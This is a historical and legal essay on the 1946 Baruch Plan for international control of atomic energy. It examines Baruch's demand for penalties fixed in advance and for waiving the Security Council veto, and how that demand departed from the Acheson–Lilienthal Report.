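# Baruch's punishment clauses and the demand to waive the Security Council veto

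## What is the Security Council veto, and what did the 1946 atomic report leave unsaid?

The Baruch Plan was the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a longtime presidential adviser, presented it on 14 June to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), a twelve-state body created for the purpose. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials, scientists and company executives had finished three months before. Baruch added two demands. He wanted the atomic treaty to fix penalties in advance for any state that broke it, which he called "condign punishment", and he wanted the great powers to waive their right to veto those penalties in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks stalled. In 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its own atomic device.

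Baruch was attacking the Security Council veto, which was barely a year old, and filling a gap left deliberately in the 1946 atomic report.

### The voting rule

The Security Council is the part of the UN responsible for peace and security. Under the Charter of the United Nations (1945) it began with eleven members. Five of them sat permanently: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elected the other six for two-year terms. (An amendment of 1965 raised the total to fifteen and the votes needed from seven to nine, but left the privilege of the five alone.)

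Under Article 27 of the Charter, any seven votes suffice on procedural matters. On "all other matters", the seven must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement is the veto, although the Charter never uses that word. If ten members vote for sanctions and one permanent member votes against, the sanctions fail. The five permanent members cannot pass anything by themselves, since they need two elected members to reach seven.

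The Council came to treat only a vote against a proposal as a veto. Taken literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote in favour, so any of them could also block a proposal by abstaining. But *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's practice up to 1954, counts sixty-four apparently non-procedural decisions that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. All five powers accepted this practice.

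It was harder to settle who decides whether a matter is procedural, and the Council was still disputing this while Baruch was asking for an exception to the veto. At San Francisco in June 1945, the sponsoring powers had stated that this preliminary question was itself open to the veto. The issue arose on 26 June 1946, twelve days after Baruch's speech, when the Council voted on a resolution about keeping the question of Spain on its agenda. The Council's Mexican president ruled that the resolution was procedural and had passed by nine votes to two. A permanent member objected. Eight members then voted to uphold the ruling and two permanent members voted against it. The president concluded that his ruling had been defeated because all five permanent members had to agree, though one elected member remarked that the vote had upheld it. Two weeks later, the Council treated an invitation to Canada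 to join its discussion of a UNAEC report as procedural, and approved it despite a Soviet vote against.

### Punishing a permanent member

The Council's power to compel comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may act with air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Such enforcement action is binding, unlike the Council's recommendations, because all UN members have agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

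Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting only on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under a paragraph of Article 52 on settling local disputes through regional bodies. A party does not have to abstain from decisions under Chapter VII.

A permanent member accused of making bombs in breach of a treaty would have to abstain if the Council treated the matter as a dispute under Chapter VI, and the other members could recommend terms of settlement without its consent. But if someone proposed a finding under Article 39, or sanctions under Article 41, the accused could vote and block the proposal alone. It could also block such a proposal against an ally.

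The Charter's other penalties depend on the same vote. The Assembly can suspend or expel a member only when the Council recommends it. If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the state that won the case can take the matter to the Council. The Assembly may discuss threats to the peace and make recommendations about them, but under Article 11 it must refer to the Council any question that calls for action. Regional organisations also need the Council's authorisation for enforcement action, except for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War.

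Self-defence is the main ground on which the Charter lets states use force without the Council's approval. Under Article 51, nothing in the Charter impairs the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States that use the right must report to the Council immediately, but they do not need its consent, so a veto cannot stop them. If anything, a veto prolongs the right by keeping the Council from taking those measures. For atomic weapons, the difficulty is that the right depends on an armed attack. A government that seizes a reactor on its own soil or secretly builds a bomb has not, on any ordinary reading, launched one, and a control treaty that took effect only after an attack would be of little use.

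A majority could not rewrite the rule either. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Changes proposed by a special review conference under Article 109 need the same ratification, so each of the five permanent members can block any amendment that would remove its veto. Under Article 103, a state's obligations under the Charter also prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Anyone who wanted an exception for atomic energy in 1946 therefore needed Soviet consent in some form.

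### Why Washington wanted the veto

The United States drafted the text of the veto, although the Soviet Union used it most in the early years. At the Dumbarton Oaks talks of 1944, where the wartime allies sketched the new organisation, the Soviet delegates wanted a veto that could block even discussion, while the British thought that a party to a dispute should not vote on it. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (U.S. Delegation, 1945) records the compromise that the Americans offered at Yalta on 6 February 1945, in nearly the words that became Article 27. The compromise already included the narrow duty to abstain, tied to the section on peaceful settlement.

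American officials had looked for a weaker veto and given up. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, quotes an explanation by Ruth Russell, who wrote on American policy towards the UN. By Russell's account, the Western powers knew that the veto would reward inaction when the great powers disagreed and action mattered most. American experts tried for a long time to find a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. Every version failed because the administration would not let the Council order American forces into some unknown future operation without American consent. Even officials who felt less strongly could not imagine Congress giving that much authority to an untried organisation. Truman later wrote that all the experts, civil and military, had favoured the veto, and that the Senate would not have passed any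 arrangement without it.

Article 43 of the Charter was another safeguard on this point. Members were to supply troops through special agreements with the Council, each subject to ratification at home, and no such agreement existed in 1946. But such an agreement would have settled only how many troops a country held ready and where, while the veto let Washington block any Council decision to send them.

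The waiver that Baruch demanded in 1946 went against his own government's position of the year before. Wu calls this a significant departure and attributes it in large part to the awe that the bomb inspired. The earlier American position also makes the Soviet attachment to the veto look less peculiar, because Moscow was defending a protection that the Americans had thought indispensable for themselves, even though they could count on far more friendly votes than Moscow could.

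### A commission that answered to the Council

Those friendly votes had already shaped the commission in which Baruch spoke. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, the three partners in the wartime bomb project, proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, took the proposal to a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow that December. The Soviets had placed atomic energy last on a long agenda, and they accepted the proposal with surprising ease. But they insisted that the commission, though created by the General Assembly, report to the Security Council and be accountable to it "in matters affecting security".

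The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* stresses that this difference was more than procedural. The majority ruled in the Assembly, and most states there stood closer to Washington than to Moscow. In the Council, the Soviet Union could stop any commission action it objected to. Byrnes accepted the condition, and on 24 January 1946 the Assembly adopted the Moscow text unchanged and without a dissenting vote.

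The new UNAEC had one delegate from each member of the Council, plus Canada. Its task was to make proposals on exchanging basic scientific information, controlling atomic energy so that states used it only for peaceful ends, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and setting up safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" against violation and evasion. Its task did not include proposing punishments. The Moscow condition concerned the commission's own work, and meant that a veto could stop a plan before it became a treaty. Whatever the ministers had agreed in Moscow, the Charter already gave the five permanent members a veto over how the Council dealt with a state that later broke the treaty.

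### The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme

The United States now needed a proposal, and on 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading organisers of wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee recruited a five-man Board of Consultants to work out the plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the Board. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its expert on the bomb, and the other three, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, were executives at a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric. They worked almost full time for less than two months. In the letter sending the report to Byrnes on 17 March,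 Acheson (1946, *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*) repeated the Board's description of it as "a place to begin".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons as unrealistic, and held that a ban backed by inspectors offered no promise of adequate security either. It proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself carry out every dangerous activity. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, build and operate the reactors and separation plants that make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the safer work, such as running research reactors and producing isotopes for laboratories, under licence and with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or adulterated so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. One advantage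 of this arrangement was that violations would be easier to identify. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for, as they would if states could mine for peaceful purposes. The report emphasized this point in its chapter on the Authority's functions, and argued that a secret programme running all the way from ore to bomb would be too large to hide.

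A government could still send soldiers into a plant on its own territory, and the Board accepted that the Authority could not keep them out. A UN guard would be "little more than a token". Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a state which seized those within its borders would gain nothing its rivals could not match from theirs. The seizure would also be visible at once, and in its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that "a year or more" would then pass before the violator had enough weapons to influence a war. The whole scheme depends on this interval, the warning time. The Board's estimate assumed that the Authority had kept stockpiles small, stored as much as it could in denatured or dilute form, and designed the plants to be hard to convert. The estimate was also for a useful arsenal, and a first bomb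 might come sooner.

### What the Board left out

The Board had a fair idea of what would happen in that year. Wu reprints a sketch by one of the group in which the "Pooh-Bah" of an imaginary Ruritania throws out the Authority's staff and seizes a factory. The other member states ask what has become of their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, sending their bombers to the atomic plant first. None of this went into the report, which does not cover who would declare a violation, what penalty would follow, or whether the violator could vote on the question.

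According to Wu, Conant cautioned the Board at the outset to leave sanctions to the Security Council, and a Board member later said it would be presumptuous for technical consultants to pronounce on such a political subject. The Department of Energy's historians say the writers omitted sanctions intentionally, because they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. The two explanations are compatible, and an episode during the drafting makes the second plausible. When Acheson's committee asked for a section on the stages by which the United States would hand over its plants and knowledge, the consultants were unhappy, partly because they thought it bad tactics to imply distrust of other nations. They agreed to write it because they feared somebody else would if they refused. Nobody on the committee seems to have pressed them to write about sanctions.

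In the report, the Board suggested that the Security Council could oversee the Authority, and compared the job to that of a congressional appropriations committee or the Bureau of the Budget. The Board did not discuss how the Council would vote.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* comes closest to a doctrine of enforcement in its section on the transition to international control, where the Board wrote that a seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent" and would leave other nations able to take counter-action "either alone or in concert". The sentence doesn't mention a Council vote. The Council could act under Chapter VII against a small country without a protector, but the Charter let a permanent member block any penalty against itself. In that case, the other states would have their own plants, about a year to respond, and whatever measures they were prepared to take without the Council's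 authority. Lilienthal and Acheson thought that was as much security as anyone could get, while Baruch's delegation thought it was little more than a warning device.

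## What exactly did Baruch propose, and how would it have worked in law?

Most of the speech that Baruch read to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946 restated the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. He kept the Authority, its monopoly of dangerous work and the distribution of its plants among the nations. His additions on punishment and the veto take up a few paragraphs near the middle and a remark or two in the opening. He closed with fourteen numbered measures, which he called the fundamental features of the plan, and none of them deals with penalties or with voting in the Security Council. The demands on punishment and the veto set his plan apart, but they were its least developed part, and his delegation had to explain them in July.

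### The clauses of the speech

Baruch made "condign punishments", meaning deserved or fitting the offence, a condition of American disarmament. The United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how only after the nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into operation and set up punishments for breaking its rules. Baruch told the delegates that earlier treaties of simple renunciation had failed, and that people now wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

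He listed five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally possessing, or separating, atomic material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- setting up or running dangerous projects without the Authority's licence, or against its terms.

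These acts are very different. Using a bomb is war. Seizing a plant would be obvious within hours, but a government might separate bomb material in a hidden building for months before an inspector found it. "Wilful interference" could mean shooting an inspector or delaying a visa application. Baruch called all the violations international crimes and set no threshold of gravity for any of them.

He didn't name any penalties either. The nations could make them "of as serious a nature" as they wished, as long as they were as immediate and certain as possible. The word "condign" suggests that each punishment should match its offence, but Baruch left others to set the scale.

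The only model he offered was a criminal trial. He said the United Nations could prescribe individual responsibility and punishment on the principles that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States were applying at Nuremberg, where their judges were still trying the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany. A minister who ordered the seizure of a plant would then be personally liable, even if he had acted for the state. This would have the advantage of punishing the people who made the decision and sparing the population, which an embargo or a bombing raid would harm. But the Nuremberg defendants were on trial because their country had surrendered and the victors had arrested them. Nobody could arrest the ministers of an undefeated great power, and Baruch proposed no court to try them.

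He was blunter about the veto. He said it would be a deception not to admit that punishment "goes straight to the veto power", since the Charter allowed penalties only if each of the five great powers agreed. The sentence people remembered was "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" to renounce the atom as a weapon. This wording rules out a veto by the violator and also one cast by another permanent member on the violator's behalf.

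Baruch limited this demand just before he made it, saying he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". The five powers would therefore keep it for everything else. It is less clear how firm this limit was, because a few sentences later he said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed a guarantee against other weapons, including bacteriological weapons and gas, and even against war itself. He hoped that success with the atom would lead to these wider guarantees. A government that valued its veto could reasonably wonder whether the exception would be extended to them as well.

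His reason for the waiver was speed. Another country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. But once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, and "perhaps even in a much shorter time" if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he told the delegates, and there would be too little time between violation and punishment for a long discussion of what to do. (H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister who became the UNAEC's first chairman, cabled the essential parts of the speech home the same day. Evatt (1946), in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, kept the twelve-month estimate and the veto sentence but dropped the line about debate.)

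This argument supports Baruch's demand for penalties agreed in advance better than his demand to waive the veto. If time is short, it makes sense to settle the penalties beforehand so that nobody has to negotiate them in a crisis. But a veto stops the Council altogether, and would do so even if the violator needed ten years to build a bomb. Twelve months is also a fairly long time for a council that can meet within days, and Baruch remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. The better argument for the waiver is that a guilty state will vote to acquit itself.

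### What Baruch left open

Baruch didn't say who would establish that a violation had occurred. The Authority was the obvious candidate, since it would have the inspectors and the plants, and he said that anyone else's visible operation of a dangerous plant would be an "unambiguous danger signal". But such a signal would not itself be a ruling that a violation had occurred, and he left it unclear whether the Security Council would have to accept the Authority's finding or could hold its own inquiry.

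Baruch also did not say who would carry out a penalty. The Authority as he described it had managers, scientists and inspectors but no troops. If the Security Council was to act without a veto, he needed to explain whether it would do so on the ordinary seven votes out of eleven, on a larger majority, or automatically, without a vote. He claimed that prevention and punishment were already implicit in the statement the Soviet Union had signed at Moscow in December 1945. He cited no passage from it, and the terms of reference agreed there mention safeguards against violation but no penalties.

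TIME reported that he finished in an atmosphere of warm approval, and that delegates talking in corners afterwards called the veto clause "unrealistic".

### The third memorandum

The American delegation went into more detail in three memoranda, dated 2, 5 and 12 July in the State Department's *Memoranda elaborating United States proposals of June 14, 1946* (1947). Their full text is also in an annex to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). In the first, the delegation outlined a treaty and listed ways to deal with violations: special investigations, the withdrawal of licences, court proceedings and, for serious cases, referral to the Security Council. In the second, it described the Authority's powers and promised proposals on enforcement and sanctions. Those proposals should have come in the third memorandum, on the Authority's relations with the UN.

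It starts from the claim that the Charter's drafters had not considered atomic energy, and that the Charter must adapt to survive. No existing UN body could own mines or run reactors, so a treaty would have to create a new one, the Authority. The delegation wanted other bodies to accept the Authority's findings unless those findings were clearly wrong or outside its powers. It then sorted the Authority's decisions by how serious they were.

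The Authority would have the final say on administrative matters. A violation too small to threaten the peace might go to a review board. If the offender ignored the board's ruling, the Council would enforce it as a procedural matter, by any seven votes and without a veto. The delegation reasoned that defying a proper order creates a situation that the Council must deal with, however small the original offence. Offences serious enough to threaten the peace would go to the Council and also fall under Article 51, the Charter's article on self-defence.

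The treaty would define which acts counted as serious offences, and the delegation repeated Baruch's five as examples. The Authority would find the violation and immediately certify it to the Council, the General Assembly and every state that had signed the treaty. The Council would then have "full jurisdiction", subject to the principle that no signatory could use its vote to block enforcement. The delegation wanted to ensure that an offender could not find protection in "his own or another's negation" of joint action, so it kept the broad reading of Baruch's sentence, under which the offender's allies would lose the veto as well.

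Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, pointed out on 24 July that the Authority would decide which class a case belonged to, and therefore whether the case reached the Council at all. Under the American scheme, a certificate from the Authority would also remove the veto, so a body of managers and engineers would in effect decide which voting rule the Security Council used. The American delegation provided no way for an accused state to contest a certificate before the Council acted on it. It suggested that the International Court of Justice might hear legal disputes about the treaty, but added that the Court must never delay the Council.

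The Americans limited the exception. If a breach of the atomic treaty was only incidental to a larger act of aggression, the Council would deal with the whole affair under its usual powers, including the veto. They meant this as reassurance that the Council's general authority would survive. It also left a possible loophole, because a state that seized a plant during a border war could argue that the war was the main issue and that its veto still applied.

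The last part of the scheme concerned Article 51, on self-defence. An atomic bomb dropped on a country is plainly an armed attack, and the victim and its allies could respond without asking the Council. The delegation also argued that atomic weapons had made an armed attack "something entirely different" from what it used to be, so the treaty should define the term to include certain steps taken before a bomb is dropped. The delegation did not name the steps. In an analysis he gave to the same subcommittee on 8 July, Evatt had already suggested that a grave enough violation might trigger the right of self-defence.

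The third memorandum names no specific penalty for a serious offence, although sanctions had been promised, and it no longer mentions Nuremberg. The Spectator's *The Atom and the Veto* (1946), a comment published a week later, described the plan as a chance for the Russians to cooperate without giving up the veto. That was a generous reading, since the Americans plainly refused the veto to a violator. But the comment was right that the plan did not settle what would happen if a member vetoed anyway. This was "left purposely vague", with self-defence as the fallback.

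### Could a treaty take away a vote?

The American delegation argued that the waiver was legal because states would consent to it. "No State need be an unwilling party to the treaty", it wrote, and a state that signed would have given its agreement in advance. On this view, the great powers would still have to agree unanimously, but they would do so when they ratified a treaty defining the offences, and none could veto action later if it was found to have committed one. The delegation added that states could agree in advance here because they knew which weapon they were outlawing, whereas they could not do so for crises that nobody could foresee.

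This is a sound defence of a promise not to use the veto. A permanent member may vote no but does not have to, and the Charter does not stop it from promising other states that it won't. Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those of any other treaty, but it is not much of an obstacle, because a state that gives up a privilege breaks no obligation. The promise could work without amending the Charter, because the Council was coming to accept that an abstention is not a veto. An accused state could therefore keep its word by abstaining, and seven other votes would make the sanctions lawful.

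It is much harder to show that the Council could ignore a no vote once a state had cast it. The Council's voting rule comes from Article 27 of the Charter, which contains no exception for votes cast in bad faith or in breach of another agreement. A signatory that voted no would be breaking the atomic treaty, but the resolution would still lack its concurring vote. If the other members announced that the resolution had passed, any government that disliked the sanctions could answer that it had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions only "in accordance with the present Charter", and that this was not a valid decision. That answer would be especially strong from a UN member that had never signed the atomic treaty. To make the waiver hold against a state that broke its promise, the powers would have had to amend Article 27.

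The delegation tried to get round this by arguing that once the Authority had certified a violation of the treaty's rules, what remained for the Council was "essentially procedural", and procedural questions need only seven votes. This argument has some force, but only if the treaty also fixes the penalty. Suppose the treaty said that a state that seizes a plant loses all foreign trade until it gives the plant back. The Council would then only have to start the embargo, which one could reasonably call a formality. Baruch's demand for fixed penalties could therefore have supplied the best legal argument for the waiver. Without them, the Council would still have to choose between a protest, an embargo and an air raid, and that choice is hard to call procedural.

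The accused state could also claim a veto over the preliminary question of whether the matter was procedural. It would cite the Spanish case of June 1946. The majority would cite the July invitation to Canada, although inviting a state to speak is much less serious than punishing a great power.

American lawyers evidently saw some of these difficulties. In the first memorandum, the delegation listed "any necessary amendment" of the Charter among the subjects the treaty should cover. In the third, it conceded that the Authority could not be a full party before the International Court without an amendment to the Charter, and called this unfortunate. It did not concede the same about the veto, although the need for an amendment there was at least as great.

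An amendment and a treaty would both have needed Soviet ratification. An amendment would also have needed ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, and it would have reopened the Charter's most delicate bargain little more than a year after the Charter was signed. The treaty route avoided this, but it meant the waiver would rest on a promise. In its argument against the veto, the delegation itself had explained why that was unsafe. It wrote that undertakings would be illusory if the guarantee against a breach lay "solely in the conscience of the one who commits the breach". The same objection applies to a promise not to use the veto, because a government willing to break the treaty by seizing a plant would presumably also be willing to break it by casting a veto.

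The other signatories could have taken a government to court for voting no, because the third memorandum would have obliged signatories to accept the International Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes that the treaty defined. But the Security Council was to enforce the Court's judgments, so a state that had already defied the Council could do so again.

Evatt thought it a "profound error" to treat the penalties of an atomic treaty as the same thing as the Council's sanctions under Chapter VII. The Authority could cancel a licence, impose a fine or cut a country off from the industrial benefits of atomic energy without a vote in the Council. He wanted no veto inside the Authority, since a veto there would let a permanent member excuse itself or a friend from rules that bound everyone else. But he assumed that the Charter would stay as it was, and he held that it would prevail if the treaty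 conflicted with it. His scheme is legally much tidier than the American one, but it works only on offenders who still want something from the Authority, such as a power company that needs fuel. An army that has just captured a plant may want nothing more from it.

Nobody settled these questions in 1946. On 7 August Paul Hasluck, the Australian chairman of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's Legal Advisory Committee, sent its parent committee a provisional list of topics, which the commission later printed as an annex to its report. The list includes whether atomic violations could count as procedural under the Charter as it stood, what effect a treaty clause would have on Article 27, whether the Charter needed amending, how to define "armed attack" for atomic weapons, and whether to punish individuals on the Nuremberg principle. Hasluck asked what his committee should do next. In October the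 commission's main working group turned to technical safeguards, such as how to stop people from diverting ore from mines. By the end of December the commission had adopted a text denying violators any legal right to protect themselves with a veto. The Soviet Union said this text violated the Charter.

### A permanent member seizes a plant

Suppose the treaty is in force, and the Authority makes plutonium at a plant on the territory of one of the five permanent members. That country's soldiers then occupy the plant and expel the Authority's staff. By Baruch's estimate, the government could have a bomb within a year, or sooner if its engineers had prepared. The seizure would be obvious without an investigation, and every version of the American list of violations includes seizing a plant.

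Under the Charter as it stood, any UN member could bring the seizure before the Security Council, which could recommend under Chapter VI that the accused state hand the plant back. The state could ignore the recommendation. If a member then proposed an embargo under Chapter VII, a veto would defeat it even if the vote were ten to one. Alexandre Parodi, the French delegate, put much the same case to Gromyko on 6 August, asking what would happen if the suspect were one of the powers with a veto and whether it would count as a party to a dispute. Gromyko replied that the Charter was clear on all such matters. The Charter did clearly leave the Council unable to order anything in such a case. Other states could still stop trading with the violator on their own, and the Authority could stop supplying it, but no state would be obliged to join in.

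Under the waiver, the Authority issues its certificate on the first day, and the treaty forbids the accused state to veto the Council's response. If that state keeps its promise and abstains, seven votes are enough to impose an embargo that binds every UN member. This is a real gain over the Charter, but as the months pass the Council must still agree on a penalty, which the Americans never specified.

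The waiver would bind the other great powers as well as the offender. Under the American reading, the United States could not veto an attack on another country's plant, even if it thought the attack reckless, because its veto would protect the offender. Seven other members could then vote for a war that Washington opposed, which American planners had refused to accept in 1944. The United States would have lost its veto in this field, but it had some protection because it had signed no agreement placing troops at the Council's disposal, so the Council would have had no American forces to send.

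Suppose the accused state votes no despite its promise. If the Council's president follows Article 27 in announcing the result, the sanctions fail, as they would have without a waiver. If the president rules that the vote doesn't count, the accused state challenges the ruling, and the Council debates procedure while the plant keeps running. The majority might well prevail. Ten governments determined to impose an embargo probably wouldn't give up over a procedural objection, and they could fairly say that their opponent had broken its word twice. But they would then be enforcing the treaty through their own determination, which they could have shown without a waiver. The broken promise would still give them a better case to put to hesitant allies and their own publics.

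The Americans wanted to define Article 51 so that states could respond to a violation without a Council vote that could be vetoed. If the treaty counted seizing a plant as an armed attack, the other signatories could use force at once, alone or together, and would only need to report what they had done to the Council. The accused state could propose that the Council order them to stop, but any permanent member among them could protect the group by vetoing the order.

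It is doubtful that a treaty could stretch the words so far. Gromyko objected that the proposal entirely changed the meaning of the article, and that the Americans probably meant to do this by agreement rather than by amending the Charter. The Charter forbids the use of force between states, with a narrow exception for self-defence, and Article 103 gives that ban priority over any later treaty. If taking over a building on one's own territory is not an armed attack under the Charter, an atomic treaty cannot make it lawful to bomb the building in response. The Americans could answer that their treaty would interpret the Charter without contradicting it, and that a violator that had signed the definition could hardly complain. The Spectator thought the new definition "sound common sense", and a right of self-defence does offer little protection if a country must wait for a bomb to fall before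 using it.

The wider definition would be open to abuse, because there was no list of the "certain steps" and the delegation did not say whether states would have to wait for the Authority's certificate before acting on them. A government looking for a pretext could treat a dispute over an inspector's access as the first move in an atomic attack.

Self-defence also lacks the immediacy and certainty that Baruch had asked of punishment. Article 51 permits states to act but does not oblige them to. That permission might be enough against a small country, but using it against a permanent member would mean choosing to start a war with a great power over a plant that had not yet produced a bomb. Governments would have less than a year to make that choice. Each might also have an Authority plant on its own soil and might find it safer to seize that plant than to fight for the other.

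## How did the clauses become American policy?

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson sent his committee's report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC. He named him to the post a day later. Baruch, who was seventy-five, had made a fortune in finance and had advised presidents since the First World War, but he had taken no part in writing the plan he was to present. Within three months he had persuaded Truman, against the unanimous advice of the groups that had produced the report, to add penalties to the plan and to demand that the great powers give up their veto over them.

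### Why Truman chose Baruch

The choice of Baruch had a lot to do with Congress. In Wu's reading, the administration believed that Baruch, whom the public and both parties trusted, would give it more room to negotiate. It had little room because Congress was still fighting over who should control atomic energy at home, and many members wanted to release as little information as possible, even to allies. During the war, Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that their countries would keep collaborating on atomic energy after it ended. In April 1946 Truman told the British that the agreement covered only basic science and that they could expect no practical help with building plants.

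The appointment reassured the Senate at once. Baruch gave the Foreign Relations Committee a written assurance that there would be no treaty and no disclosure of information without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. The committee's chairman then promised to confirm him without a hearing. Baruch had therefore made commitments to the Senate before he proposed anything to the Soviet Union. A note to Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* dates his service from 6 April.

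Congress wrote a similar condition into law in the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed on 26 July. The Act banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" were in place. Because the Act came six weeks after Baruch's speech, it cannot explain the speech, but its wording suggests the test his plan would have had to meet. Safeguards can be enforceable without penalties fixed in advance, but a treaty with no enforcement provisions, such as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have produced, would have been hard to defend under that test.

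Later writers have been less impressed than the Senate was with Truman's choice of Baruch. The Society for U.S. Intellectual History's review (S-USIH, 2026) of Alex Wellerstein's book on Truman and the bomb lists the choice among the president's "notable missteps", along with his support for atomic tests and his approval of the hydrogen bomb. The review also describes Truman as revolted by nuclear weapons and trusting in diplomacy. If that is right, his attempt to win domestic support for an agreement by appointing Baruch made it harder to reach one with other countries.

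### Baruch's circle

Baruch wanted a plan of his own. He resented that the State Department had published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in late March as a basis for discussion, because people might take it for settled policy and him for a "messenger boy". He went to Truman and Byrnes, and was not satisfied until they assured him that his own views would count. Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much power this gave him. According to the Department of Energy, he adopted most of the report after several months of give and take.

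Baruch brought in men he knew. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Bayard Swope was a former newspaperman who had headed the New York State Racing Commission. Richard Tolman, who had advised General Groves on science during the war, became the delegation's science adviser.

Baruch also asked Acheson's committee and the Board of Consultants to stay on and help him. They declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to oppose him publicly if they disagreed with his position. The two sides met occasionally that spring but never worked together steadily.

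Hancock was not sorry. He thought the problems of atomic control quickly became political rather than scientific, and that scientists were "unbending and calculating" in their own field and just as inflexible in foreign affairs. The description was odd, since most of the Board's members were company executives, but it helps explain why the delegation felt free to overrule the Board on penalties. If penalties were political, the consultants had no special standing on them, and the Board had said much the same of itself when it left sanctions out.

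### Hancock's doubt

The argument over enforcement started before Baruch formally took office. On 5 April Oppenheimer came to Baruch's home to go through the report. Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* the points Oppenheimer added to the written text, including his view that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood. Oppenheimer still wanted the United States to make an honourable offer, to find out whether the Soviet government had the will to cooperate.

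Hancock was bothered by Oppenheimer's confidence that the American people would act quickly if another country broke the rules. He compared this with German and Japanese rearmament before the war. Everyone had known quite well what those countries were doing, he wrote, but the others had not prepared. He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even if it had received the information officially. He also thought that attacking with atomic bombs merely because some foreign nation had stepped out of line would put a great strain on "the moral fibre of America". He called this "the crux of the issue before us".

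It was a good objection because the Board's scheme depended on warning time, which would help only if governments acted on the warning. In the 1930s, governments had mostly waited despite being warned.

But Hancock's doubt is at least as much a problem for penalties as for warnings. If Americans would not attack a country that they knew to be arming, a treaty clause seems unlikely to make them do it. The best reply is that a prior commitment changes the decision, because a president who had signed a treaty naming the offence could tell the public that he was keeping a promise, one the allies had also made. That might persuade a hesitant government to impose an embargo. It is much more doubtful that it would persuade one to wage atomic war, which is what Hancock was writing about.

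### The May meeting

In May, Baruch's delegation met Acheson's committee and the Board of Consultants to discuss what the United States should propose. The committee and the consultants wanted to keep the plan as it was, without sanctions. Baruch's delegation thought a plan without sanctions would be only a warning device, not a secure system.

According to Wu, the committee and the Board unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable in the politics of the time. Their agreement is more impressive because they were a mixed group. They did not claim that their own plan was airtight, and Lilienthal granted that it was only a warning device. He and Acheson argued that no plan could provide absolute security, so it made no sense to reject theirs for failing to do so.

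The two sides also disagreed about how long the warning would last. The Board estimated a year or more, while Baruch estimated "3 months to a year" and added that new technology could shorten even that. Wu could not tell where Baruch had got the figure. The estimates may differ partly because the Board was counting the time needed to build a useful arsenal, not a first bomb. By the time of his speech, Baruch had moved closer to the Board, estimating twelve months.

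Nobody seems to have changed position. The Board wrote to Baruch that month, and Baruch kept pressing Byrnes for a policy that included penalties.

### Baruch's reasons

Baruch regarded penalties as the indispensable part of any agreement. Wu takes her account of his thinking from *The New World* (1962), the official history of the American atomic programme by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Baruch knew that war was the ultimate penalty and might prove necessary, and that demanding immediate punishment would set the United States "athwart of the veto power". He accepted this because he thought punishment would be meaningless if a violator could block it.

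Baruch also thought Americans should know how little protection the warning in the report offered. Many people would hear that the United States had a plan to control the atomic bomb and assume that it protected them. He did not believe they would, or should, trust a pact that forbade bombs but set out no consequences for a government that built them. He also had a practical worry, because he would have to defend a treaty before the Senate. The United States would be giving up the only atomic bombs in the world, and senators would ask what it was getting in return.

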